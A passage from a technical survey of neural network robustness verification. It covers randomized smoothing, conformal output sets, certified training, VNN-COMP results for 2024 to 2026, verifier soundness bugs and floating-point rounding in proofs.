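The third row probably contains a misprint. With 100,000 samples, σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius of 2, so the noise level was more likely 1.00 and the accuracy without perturbation lower than stated. Either way, certifying larger radii takes more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise.

In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that had been shown to work on full-size ImageNet photographs. When both used the same small residual network, smoothing also certified more images than the strongest deterministic competitor at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the competitor's training method, which regularised the network so heavily that many of its weights became zero.

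A later method, denoised smoothing, reduces the effect of the noise by putting a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise, in front of the classifier. The base classifier $f$ then consists of both networks. The first removes noise from each noisy copy, and the second labels the result. The certificate stays valid because the theorem holds for any $f$, and a better denoiser can raise $p_A$. This method requires more computation because the diffusion model must process every noisy copy.

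*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) compares recent methods on ImageNet. Smoothing combined with training on adversarial examples, a method from 2020, reaches 45% at radius 1 and 28% at radius 2, eight and nine points above the 2019 results. Plain smoothing takes about three minutes per image in this comparison. The paper's own method, GENELLIPS, is more accurate than every earlier method except those with diffusion models, which are more accurate but take 9 to 12 times as long as GENELLIPS.

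*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* tries to reduce the amount of sampling. It approximates the network near the image by a linear function and calculates how the noise passes through that function. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and almost ten times faster certification. Cohen and colleagues' proof does not need a linear approximation, so the approximation deserves the closest check before anyone relies on the faster certificates.

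### An output set from random samples

Conformal inference works directly on the original network and produces an output set, as reachability analysis does. It is the sampling-based mode of NNV and n2v. The basic version, as described in VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, part of the NNV documentation, has four steps:

1. Draw random inputs from the perturbation set and run the network on them. For each output $k$, record the average $c_k$ and a typical spread $\tau_k$.
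2. Draw $m$ new inputs in a fixed way, for example uniformly, and give each one a score, its largest deviation in any output: $R=\max_k |y_k-c_k|/\tau_k$.
3. Sort the scores and select one near the top, $R_\ell$.
4. Return the box in which every output $k$ lies within $\tau_k R_\ell$ of $c_k$.

A new input's output falls inside the box exactly when its score is at most $R_\ell$. The guarantee has two probabilities, coverage and confidence. Coverage is the share of random inputs whose outputs lie in the box. Confidence is the probability that the $m$ calibration inputs produce a box with at least the stated coverage.

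Tumlin and colleagues ask for 99.9% of each and use 9,230 calibration inputs. This number matches a box based on the second-highest score, the choice that Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, also make. Such a box has too little coverage only if at most one of the 9,230 inputs is among the 0.1% with the highest scores. The probability of this is

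$$0.999^{9230}+9230\cdot0.001\cdot0.999^{9229}\approx0.001.$$

The calculation does not involve the number of layers, neurons or outputs, but it assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs. The verifier also has to repeat the sampling for every new image.

With millions of outputs, the box can become much larger than necessary, because one score has to cover the worst deviation in any output. To reduce this excess, NNV can train a small substitute network to imitate the original. It computes a star set for the substitute with ordinary reachability analysis, uses conformal inference to bound the difference between the two networks, and enlarges the star set by that bound. The differences are usually much smaller than the outputs, so the final set is tighter.

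NNV ran out of time or memory on the substitute when many pixels could change, so scale is a problem again. Hashemi and colleagues replace the substitute with a projection. They collect a few thousand sampled outputs, take the smallest convex set that contains them, and move each new output to the nearest point of that set. Conformal inference then bounds how far the outputs have to move. The method needs no training or reachability analysis. They applied it to networks that label every pixel of an image.

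### Most perturbations or all of them

NNV checks a conformal set against the unsafe set as it would any star set. As Tumlin and colleagues point out, the set may omit the outputs of some inputs, so the answer "unsat" holds only with the stated coverage and confidence. Other tools attach no probability to their answers. SobolBox, another entrant in the 2026 competition, may answer "unsat" when its searches find no output that violates the property. Its developer calls such answers high-confidence but unsound.

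The toy classifier shows that a conformal guarantee can be correct even when a counterexample exists. If class 1 scored 1.99996 instead of 2.5, the classifier would fail on one hundred-thousandth of the input square, including the point (1, 0), where class 2 scores 2. A conformal upper limit on the class 2 score, calibrated on 9,230 uniformly drawn inputs, is the second-highest score in the sample. This limit falls below 1.99996 in about 99.6% of runs, and the tool then returns "unsat" although the network is not robust. The guarantee is still correct because far more than 99.9% of random inputs are safe, but an attacker could choose (1, 0) instead of drawing an input at random.

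The gap grows with the number of pixels. If each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes at random by up to ε, most of the changes cancel out when the values are summed. The change in the sum has a standard deviation of only 32ε, and 99.9% of random changes move the sum by less than about 105ε. An attacker who raises every value by ε moves it by 3,072ε, about 29 times as far. For small changes, a logit behaves much like a weighted sum, so the same cancellation occurs.

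Conformal sets are therefore suited to random disturbances, such as sensor noise, if the sampling imitates them well. Hashemi and colleagues suggest a variant that allows the inputs to follow a different distribution from the samples, but leave it to future work. Allowing for moderate shifts would not cover an attacker who always picks the same rare input, because that shift is extreme. Smoothing covers this attacker, but its guarantee holds only for the classifier that votes over noisy copies of the input.

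| | Deterministic proof | Randomized smoothing | Conformal output set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object certified | original network, for every input in the set | smoothed classifier, for every input within the radius | original network, for a stated share of random inputs |
| Norm | usually maximum norm; Euclidean for networks with built-in limits | Euclidean with Gaussian noise; other noise gives other norms | any perturbation set that can be sampled |
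| What can fail | the verifier may answer "unknown" | a certificate is false with probability up to α; a prediction may abstain | rare inputs can fall outside the set; the coverage claim itself can be false with a small chosen probability |
| Scale reached | VGG16 (138 million parameters) for tiny input sets; billions of parameters with built-in limits | ImageNet classifiers, at thousands of runs or more per image | networks with up to 66 million parameters, at hundreds to thousands of runs per image |

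## Which classifiers are verified, and how well?

Verifiers do best on classifiers trained to be easy to verify, for example by keeping the number of unstable neurons low. The best guarantees therefore come from certified training, which uses a verifier's bounds during training. The annual verification competition tests current verifiers on such networks and many others.

### Training on worst-case margins

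Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is small when the network does well. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, depends only on the margins $m_i=f_y(x)-f_i(x)$ of the correct class over its rivals:

$$\ell(m)=\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{i\neq y}e^{-m_i}\Bigr).$$

Certified training uses the same formula but replaces each margin with $\underline m_i$, a guaranteed lower bound on that margin over the whole ε-ball. The loss never rises when a margin grows, so $\ell(\underline m)$ is an upper bound on the loss at every image in the ball, including the worst adversarial example.

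In the toy classifier, both margins at the centre are 2.5, which gives a loss of 0.15. The interval bounds on the margins, −1.5 and 0.5, give a loss of 1.81. The network is robust, but the high loss still makes training change the weights until the bounds improve.

Gowal and colleagues combined the two losses,

$$L=(1-\kappa)\,\ell(m)+\kappa\,\ell(\underline m),$$

and computed $\underline m$ with interval bound propagation. They started with κ and ε at zero and raised both gradually, so that the network could first learn to classify.

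Intervals seem like a poor choice, because they are the loosest bounds in use. But training can change the network until intervals are tight on it. Suppose that it shrinks the weights on $x_2$ in the toy classifier from ±1 to ±c:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+c\,x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-c\,x_2).$$

Each ReLU input now has radius 1 + c, so the interval bound on the margin over class 2 is 0.5 − 2c. The true minimum stays at 0.5 for every c from 0 to 1, because the maximum score of class 2 is still 2, reached at the input (1, 0). When c is below 0.25, interval bounds alone prove the network robust. But the network then makes little use of $x_2$, so accuracy falls if $x_2$ helps to tell the classes apart.

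Training with tighter bounds has often produced lower certified accuracy, even though tighter bounds should cause less of this damage. One likely reason is that tighter bounds can change abruptly. In the original toy classifier, CROWN's lower bound on the class 3 margin was −0.5. Adding a constant of −0.01 to the first hidden neuron's input shifts its range to −2.01 to 1.99, so the slope of its lower line switches from 1 to 0 and the bound jumps to 0.5. Training follows gradients, which describe gradual changes but not jumps like this. The interval bound is 0.5 in both cases. Intervals are also quick to compute, which matters when training needs the bounds millions of times.

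Newer methods use the interval loss more sparingly. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and others published in 2024, replaces the ordinary loss $\ell(m)$ with the loss on an adversarial example and adds the interval loss with an adjustable weight. A small weight preserves more of the network's accuracy, but intervals can then no longer prove most images robust, so the trained network has to be verified with branch and bound.

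### Certified accuracy in 2026

Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained them with MTL-IBP and describes them as state of the art. All six use CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional design, in a standard or a wider version. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The upper end of each range in the last column counts images that timed out as robust.

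| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
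| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

At ε = 2/255, the verifier found counterexamples for about the same share of images on both CIFAR-10 networks, 10.9% on the standard network and 10.8% on the wide one. These shares follow from the first three percentages in each row, because every correctly labeled image is either proved robust, refuted by a counterexample or left undecided. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower because the verifier ran out of time on more images. The wide network could be the more robust of the two, but nobody can tell until a verifier settles the remaining 1,433 images.

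The verifier rarely times out on the networks trained for ε = 8/255, but these networks are much less accurate. They mislabel more than 40% of the unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, whereas good ordinary networks mislabel fewer than 5%. Training for a large ε probably has to rely more on the interval loss, which leaves the verifier with fewer hard cases.

Across all six networks, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 images (5%) undecided. At 1,000 seconds each, these images alone took about 830 hours. Kaulen concludes that verification is becoming a bottleneck for certified training, because a more robust network has limited practical value if nobody can prove its robustness in a reasonable time.

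### How the competition works

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Participants and other researchers propose benchmarks, each a set of related instances. The networks come as ONNX files, which different machine learning programs can read, and the specifications as VNN-LIB files. The organisers run all the tools on rented Amazon servers. Each team chooses one of three server types of equal cost, two with a graphics processor and one with 64 ordinary processor cores. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools ran on graphics processors.

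The proposer of a benchmark sets its time limits, which should total no more than six hours. The organisers measure each tool's startup time and allow for it. A correct answer earns 10 points regardless of speed, and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and add up these scores over all benchmarks.

The scaling gives every benchmark the same weight, whatever its size. One benchmark on control systems has 12 instances, and another on sentence classification has 1,080. The best tools solved every instance in both, so each instance was worth about 8.3 points of the final score in the control benchmark and 0.09 in the sentence benchmark.

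The penalty can also change a ranking. On the sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 that the organisers counted as wrong, which left it with −3,270 points and a score of zero. If it had answered "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have scored about 89 on this benchmark. Its total would have risen from 1,725.5 to 1,814.7, just ahead of PyRAT, which came third with 1,813.6.

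Since 2024 the competition has had two tracks. The regular track contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for (24 in 2026), and the extended track contains the rest (6 in 2026).

### Three years of rankings

α,β-CROWN won in all three of the most recent years. The table combines the 2026 results with those from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and from Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. Scores are for the regular track, which had 16 benchmarks in 2025.

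| Tool | 2024 place | 2025 score (of 1,600) | 2026 score (of 2,400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,566.9 (1st) | 2,344.0 (1st) |
| vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 (2nd) |
| PyRAT | 2 | 1,228.4 (3rd) | 1,813.6 (3rd) |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 1,430.2 (2nd) | 1,725.5 (4th) |
| NNV | 5 | 796.4 (5th) | 1,149.5 (5th) |
| CORA | 7 | 987.2 (4th) | 1,055.5 (6th) |
| nnenum | 4 | 740.3 (6th) | 489.3 (11th) |

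The 2025 organisers also calculated scores under a more lenient rule for counterexamples. Under that rule, α,β-CROWN scored the full 1,600 points, and the top four places stayed the same. Scores from different years are hard to compare because the benchmarks and competitors change.

Unusually, a language model wrote most of the code for vibecheck, the newcomer in second place. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University developed it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques: bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and α-CROWN's adjustable slopes. The developers say its branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors may be new.

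On the regular track, vibecheck solved 3,108 of 3,373 instances with no penalties, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 with one penalty. This is good evidence that a coding model can help experienced researchers build a competitive verifier quickly. It is weaker evidence about what a newcomer could achieve, because Bak had already worked on nnenum and the ImageStar method. The lack of penalties doesn't establish that all of vibecheck's proofs are correct, since the true answers to most instances are unknown.

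According to both reports, the best tools combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound and run on graphics processors.

### Six sets of image classifiers

Most of the unsolved problems involve images. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. It failed to solve 209 instances, of which 122 come from five sets of image classifiers and 83 from vision transformers and an object detector.

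The table describes six image-classification benchmarks, including the five that together contain most of the unsolved classifier instances. The last column shows the average where the limits vary or the report gives only a total.

| Benchmark | Networks | Parameters | ε | Instances | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 residual | 2.5–3.8 million | no value given | 200 | 100 s |
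| TinyImageNet | 1 residual | 3.6 million | no value given | 200 | 100 s |
| VGG16 | 1 convolutional | 138 million | no value given; from one pixel to all | 18 | 20 min on average |
| Traffic signs | 3 binarised | 0.9–1.8 million | 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 | 45 | 8 min |
| CORA | 9 fully connected | 0.6–1.1 million | no value given | 180 | 30 s on average |
| Certified training | 6 CNN-7 | no value given | 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 | 60 | 6 min on average |

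The missing values of ε are a weakness of the documentation, because a solve rate means little without the size of the perturbations. The ε values for traffic signs are presumably brightness levels out of 255, because if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest ε would cover every possible image.

The benchmarks are difficult in different ways. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks are deep, with 17 or 19 convolutional layers. The larger CIFAR-100 network is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The CORA benchmark, which the developers of the tool CORA proposed, uses one network design with seven layers of 250 neurons. They trained it on three datasets in three ways: normally, with interval bounds, and with a method based on zonotopes. The benchmark's short time limits favor fast verifiers.

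The traffic-sign networks sort German road signs into 43 classes. Most or all of their weights are restricted to −1 or 1, so they use little memory and suit small devices in cars. Their layers also contain the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero and is flat everywhere else. Because it is flat, an attack cannot use its gradients directly. Any pair of lines that bounds the function from above and below must also leave a large gap around the jump.

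The next table shows how many instances the top four tools solved in 2026. Each cell lists the number of robustness proofs, then the number of counterexamples.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (200) | 127 + 33 | 125 + 33 | 88 + 31 | 104 + 33 |
| TinyImageNet (200) | 139 + 38 | 139 + 39 | 75 + 35 | 100 + 36 |
| VGG16 (18) | 18 + 0 | 16 + 0 | 15 + 0 | 15 + 0 |
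| Traffic signs (45) | 0 + 36 | 0 + 22 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 |
| CORA (180) | 25 + 127 | 25 + 127 | 24 + 126 | 24 + 127 |
| Certified training (60) | 27 + 11 | 22 + 11 | 6 + 10 | 16 + 4 |

α,β-CROWN solved every VGG16 instance, although VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table. It left 22 of the 60 instances for the much smaller CNN-7 networks undecided. The VGG16 instances may be easier partly because some of their specifications allow only a single pixel to change. These eighteen proofs do not show that tools can verify VGG16 at the ε values common for CIFAR-10.

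No tool proved any traffic-sign instance robust in 2025 or 2026. The networks are accurate on ordinary images, with up to 96% correct on the German test set, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for at least 80% of the instances in each year. The correct verdict for most instances is therefore "violated", and it is still unknown whether any of the rest can be proved robust.

α,β-CROWN solved 129 of 200 CIFAR-100 instances in 2025 and 160 of 200 in 2026, which suggests some progress. On TinyImageNet, the number solved rose only from 175 to 177. The instances differ from year to year, so part of the change may be luck. Kaulen and colleagues suggested adding benchmarks designed to track progress between years, and the 2026 report repeats the suggestion.

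### Why a solve rate is not a certified accuracy

It is tempting to read α,β-CROWN's 80% on CIFAR-100 as a statement about how robust the networks are. It isn't one, for two reasons.

A solve rate counts counterexamples as successes, along with proofs of robustness. On the CORA benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 84% of the instances, but it proved robustness for only 14% and found counterexamples for about 70%.

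The other reason is that proposers choose the instances. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, removed all images that plain CROWN could already prove robust. For CIFAR-100, they also kept the share of images with known adversarial examples to about 18%. This makes sense for a competition, since an instance that every tool solves doesn't help rank them, but the remaining images are harder to verify than typical test images. A network could therefore have high certified accuracy even if verifiers fail on half of its benchmark instances.

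The effect can be measured on the certified training benchmark, because results for the complete test sets are also available. For each network, Kaulen sorted the images by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them and drew two that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that timed out. Timeouts therefore make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the full test sets. In the competition, α,β-CROWN left 37% of the instances undecided. Taken alone, this figure would give far too low an estimate of how much of these networks' behaviour the tool can settle.

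### How far simple methods go

Kaulen also entered a basic verifier, SuperSimple. It searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent and then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN. It never splits a problem into cases, and it ran on a server without a graphics processor. Kaulen meant it as a baseline for what people can expect without expert knowledge or large computers, and as a way to spot benchmarks that have become too easy.

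SuperSimple came ninth of thirteen and solved 1,551 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 46%. The total hides a large difference between the two kinds of answer:

| | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 1,007 | 1,182 | 85% |
| Proofs | 544 | 1,982 | 27% |

A standard attack finds most of the counterexamples that the best verifier finds. Branch and bound and the other refinements help mainly with proofs. Fourteen of the baseline's answers were counted as wrong, all on a benchmark that encodes logic puzzles as networks.

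SuperSimple found 33 counterexamples for CIFAR-100, as many as α,β-CROWN, and 35 for TinyImageNet, three fewer than α,β-CROWN. It proved nothing on either benchmark, as expected, because the proposers had removed everything that CROWN can prove. On the certified training benchmark, it matched α,β-CROWN's 11 counterexamples and again had no proofs. Proving these networks robust relies on branch and bound.

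A malware classification benchmark, whose input is a grid of 4,096 values, is at the other extreme. SuperSimple solved 149 of its 150 instances, and the winner solved all 150. By Kaulen's criterion, this benchmark no longer distinguishes good verifiers from very good ones.

### Making an easy problem hard again

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University offer a different remedy for benchmarks that have become too easy. Their program ReluSplitter takes a network and a specification and makes stable neurons unstable, which produces a new network that computes the same function but is harder to verify.

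An identity shows how this is possible. Suppose that a neuron's input $z$ always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is always on, so its output is simply $z$. But the same output can also come from two neurons:

$$z=2+\mathrm{ReLU}(z-2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2-z).$$

The inputs of both new neurons range from −1 to 1, so both are unstable. Where $z=2$, the true output of the network is 2, but the upper line for the first neuron allows that neuron's output to be ½. The relaxed output of the network can therefore reach 2.5, whatever slope the verifier chooses for the second neuron's lower line. The network's behaviour has not changed, but the verifier may have to split two more neurons.

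The 2026 ReluSplitter benchmark contains 120 instances on 104 networks. Some instances are originals from earlier competitions, including ACAS Xu and small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, and others are altered versions with three times the time limit. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all 120, NeuralSAT 108, PyRAT 94 and SuperSimple 52. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of a larger set of ReluSplitter instances. The 2026 set may be easier, so the rise to 100% doesn't by itself show that the tool improved.

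ReluSplitter shows under controlled conditions that verification time depends on both the function a network computes and how it computes it. Certified training helps for the same reason, because it searches for weights that keep the computation easy to bound.

### No verifier is best on every network

In the 2026 ranking, α,β-CROWN had the highest score, alone or tied, on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks. Its developers proposed seven of the 24, some of them with colleagues, which could have given their tool an advantage. The scores show no sign of this, since all three benchmarks on which another tool scored higher were among those seven.

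Tuning is a more serious concern because developers know the benchmarks in advance and can adjust their tools to each one, although the final instances appear only after they have submitted their settings. Someone verifying a new network has no settings tuned for it. NeuralSAT's developers stress that their tool runs without any tuning, and the competition's organisers aim to reduce tuning in future years.

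König, who compared verifiers independently of the competition in his 2025 thesis, found that no single one performs best on every network. The competition's detailed results contain traces of the same pattern:

- On TinyImageNet, vibecheck found one more counterexample than α,β-CROWN in 2026.
- On a benchmark of classifiers for indoor scenes under small camera movements, PyRAT solved all 100 instances in 2025 under the strict rule for counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN solved 99.
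- On the first ACAS Xu instance in 2026, nnenum needed 0.99 seconds and α,β-CROWN 2.37, even though nnenum finished eleventh overall.

These differences are small, and the competition gives no points for speed. They matter more to someone who verifies thousands of images and pays for the computing time. Running a fast tool on every image first, and a stronger one only on those left undecided, can cost far less than running the strongest tool on all of them. It can also raise the certified accuracy, because a proof from any sound verifier counts.

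## How far can a verified verdict be trusted?

Pooling the proofs of several verifiers raises certified accuracy only if the verifiers are sound. Even when a verification method is sound, a program that implements it can return a false "proved" verdict because of a bug or rounding errors. A true verdict still covers only the specified property, which may be less than a user needs.

### Bugs in verifiers

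The competition's organisers catch false proofs mainly by comparing tools. If one tool reports a proof and another finds a valid counterexample, the proof was wrong. This check fails on the hardest instances, where nobody finds a counterexample. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for 100% of a benchmark of vision transformers, and no participant could refute any of them. Zhou and colleagues recount that the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

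That benchmark was very unlikely to expose the error, because its proposers had removed the images on which an attack succeeded. The 2026 version uses the same filter, and its proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

SoundnessBench, the set of networks with 206 hidden adversarial examples described in the first section, closes this gap. Attacks find a hidden example more easily when the wrong label has a larger lead there, so Zhou and colleagues stop widening that lead once it reaches a small set amount. Training on new adversarial examples tended to undo what the network had learned from earlier ones, so they also reuse examples from several recent rounds.

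Half of the images have no planted counterexample, so developers cannot assume that every instance is violated. The benchmark exposed bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. But it can only expose a bug when a tool returns "proved" for an instance with a planted counterexample, so a tool that times out on all of those instances passes without giving much evidence that it is sound.

The competition has used its own version since 2025. The description published that year stated that all instances were violated, so developers could tell which answer to avoid. The 2026 description mentions hidden counterexamples only in "some specifications".

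SAT ReLU, a benchmark by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, tests whether verifiers miss counterexamples or report ones that don't exist. It contains 100 random 3-SAT formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without, each turned into a network with one hidden layer. The first output reaches 1 only if the inputs solve the formula. The second output is positive whenever an input is neither 0 nor 1. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so one exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

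The second output changes gradually with the inputs, so it must be exactly 0 at every valid solution. This puts all counterexamples exactly on the edge of the property, and an input of 0.9999999 instead of 1 fails in exact arithmetic. All the wrong answers from the baseline tool SuperSimple were on this benchmark.

The competition counts invalid and missing counterexamples as wrong answers, along with false proofs. Agate, a new tool, had 955 wrong answers in 2026. Its developer told Ladner and colleagues that a last-minute bug had corrupted its counterexample output. The ACAS Xu results fit this explanation, since 47 instances there have counterexamples and Agate received 46 penalties and no credit for any counterexample.

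### When the computer rounds

Most verification methods treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits (about seven in the common 32-bit format). Almost every operation therefore rounds its result, and the order of operations can change the answer. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8+1)-10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8-10^8)+1$ gives 1.

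This can make a proof that is valid for the classifier's formula fail for the program that computes it. Suppose a program computes the toy classifier's class 1 score as $(10^8+2.5)-10^8$. In exact arithmetic the score is 2.5, and the proof of robustness from the first section holds. In 32-bit arithmetic, $10^8+2.5$ rounds to $10^8$, so class 1 scores 0 and the program assigns the corner (1, 1) to class 2.

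Few trained networks contain such extreme numbers. Rounding typically changes a logit by a tiny amount, which matters only if a margin is close to zero. A verifier can allow for this by requiring every margin to exceed a small positive number, although no single number is safe for all networks.

The verifier's own calculations are also rounded, but it can stay sound by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers describe their tool as sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but they do not claim this for graphics processors, on which most of the leading tools run.

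### What counts as a counterexample

Rounding became a practical problem in the 2025 competition. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, so an image that violated the property on the verifier's machine could satisfy it when the organisers checked. They therefore scored the competition twice, first with no tolerance and then accepting counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to $10^{-6}$.

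| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, tolerance $10^{-6}$ | Change in accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | −382 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | −12 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | −18 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | −19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Each tool lost as many proofs as it gained errors, so the additional errors were all "proved" verdicts that a newly accepted counterexample contradicted. NNV fell from fifth place to sixth, swapping places with nnenum. SobolBox's large increase in errors is unsurprising, since its "unsat" answers rest on searches instead of guaranteed bounds.

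The higher counts don't establish that the other tools' proofs were false. Suppose class 1 scored 2.0000005 in the toy classifier. The network would be robust, with a smallest margin of $5\times10^{-7}$. But with the tolerance, the point (1, 0) would still count as a counterexample, and a tool with a correct proof would lose 150 points.

The 2026 rules address this case by having the organisers check that the counterexample's input lies exactly within the perturbation set and run the network in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample overrides any "proved" verdict. If it violates the property only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool that found it still gets full points, but tools that answered "proved" keep theirs. In the example, both answers would earn 10 points although they contradict each other.

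Disregarding borderline counterexamples keeps correct proofs from being penalized, but it also means a false proof isn't penalized if the only known counterexample is borderline. The fixed environment also rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it makes borderline results reproducible without settling whether they are mathematically correct.

### Proofs that another program can check

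Users can't check a "proved" verdict the way they can check a counterexample, so they have to trust a large and complicated program. If the verifier instead writes out its proof, a much smaller program can check it, and only that smaller program has to be free of bugs.

Branch and bound already produces most of what such a proof needs. For the toy classifier, the proof that class 2 cannot win has three cases: $z_1\le0$; $z_1\ge0$ with $z_2\ge0$; and $z_1\ge0$ with $z_2\le0$. The checker first confirms that these cases cover the whole square. It then checks the bound in each case. In the first case, $h_1$ is 0 and the upper line for the other neuron gives

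$$h_2\le\tfrac12z_2+1=\tfrac12x_1-\tfrac12x_2+1.$$

Adding half of the constraint $x_1\le1$ and half of the constraint $-x_2\le1$ gives $h_2\le2$. The proof of this case is just the two weights, ½ and ½. The checker multiplies and adds, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. It must also confirm that $z_2$ lies between −2 and 2, because the upper line depends on that range.

The proof can be large because it has to cover many cases. The largest search tree mentioned earlier, with 2,535 subproblems, has 1,268 final cases if every split creates two subproblems, and each case needs its own list of weights. In a deep network, every neuron range used in the proof also needs a justification. The verifier has to store all this information, and the checker has to read it.

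No known proof format keeps every robustness proof short. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so if every robust network had a short proof of robustness, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

Both competition reports list requiring proofs for "unsat" answers as a long-term goal. They cite two 2025 papers: *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* by Elboher and colleagues. Abstraction replaces the network with a simpler one whose possible outputs include all those of the original. A proof about the simpler network can be shorter, but the checker also needs a proof that the replacement was valid.

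Until verifiers have to supply proofs, planted counterexamples remain useful because they can test any verifier, but Zhou and colleagues note that earlier proof-producing methods work only with a specific verifier. Even a checked proof that assumes exact real-number arithmetic does not cover the rounding in the program that runs the network.

### Images nobody has tested

A certificate covers the perturbation set around one test image, but users care about images the network has not seen yet. Global robustness would address this by requiring that no small change alter the label of any image.

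No useful classifier can meet this demand for every image. If we gradually change an image that the network labels "cat" into one that it labels "truck", the label must change at some point. Two images on either side of that point can be arbitrarily close and still get different labels. A workable definition must therefore exempt some images, for example those near a boundary between classes, and someone has to decide which images to exempt.

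Properties that hold for every input are easier to state when the output is not a label. The competition's cersyve benchmark contains networks meant to certify that a control system stays safe. For each network, two inequalities must hold in every state within fixed limits. Three tools solved all 12 instances in 2026, but these networks have only two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters, so the result is not evidence that the same is possible for images.

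If the test images are a random sample, certified accuracy partly answers the objection, because it estimates the share of new images from the same source that a verifier could prove robust. The best CIFAR-10 result above, a certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 images, has a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. The estimate doesn't identify which new images are robust.

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues provide some evidence that robustness carries over to new images. They estimated the critical ε of many images, which is the largest radius at which the label provably stays correct. For 12 fully connected MNIST networks, they found no statistically significant difference in critical ε between training and test images. A gap would be expected if the networks were robust only around their training images. However, there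 could still be a small difference, and the test images came from the same collection as the training images.

A user can also run a verifier on each new image as it arrives. The verifier can check that the label stays constant even when the correct label is unknown. But this can take up to 1,000 seconds per image, the time limit used for the CIFAR-10 results, which is too slow for a moving car.

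### Changes that a norm ball leaves out

Real images rarely change by a small, independent amount at each pixel. More often, the camera moves, the light changes or the object turns. If a sharp edge between black and white shifts by one pixel, some pixel values change by the full brightness range of 0 to 1. The smallest ε-ball around the original that contains the shifted image therefore has ε = 1, and it contains every possible image.

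The reply is that verifiers do not need a norm ball. They accept other input sets, and a realistic change often has few degrees of freedom. A bias field, for example, is a smooth change in brightness across an image. It can be modelled by multiplying each pixel by a polynomial in the pixel's position:

$$x'_p=x_p\sum_k c_k\,q_k(p).$$

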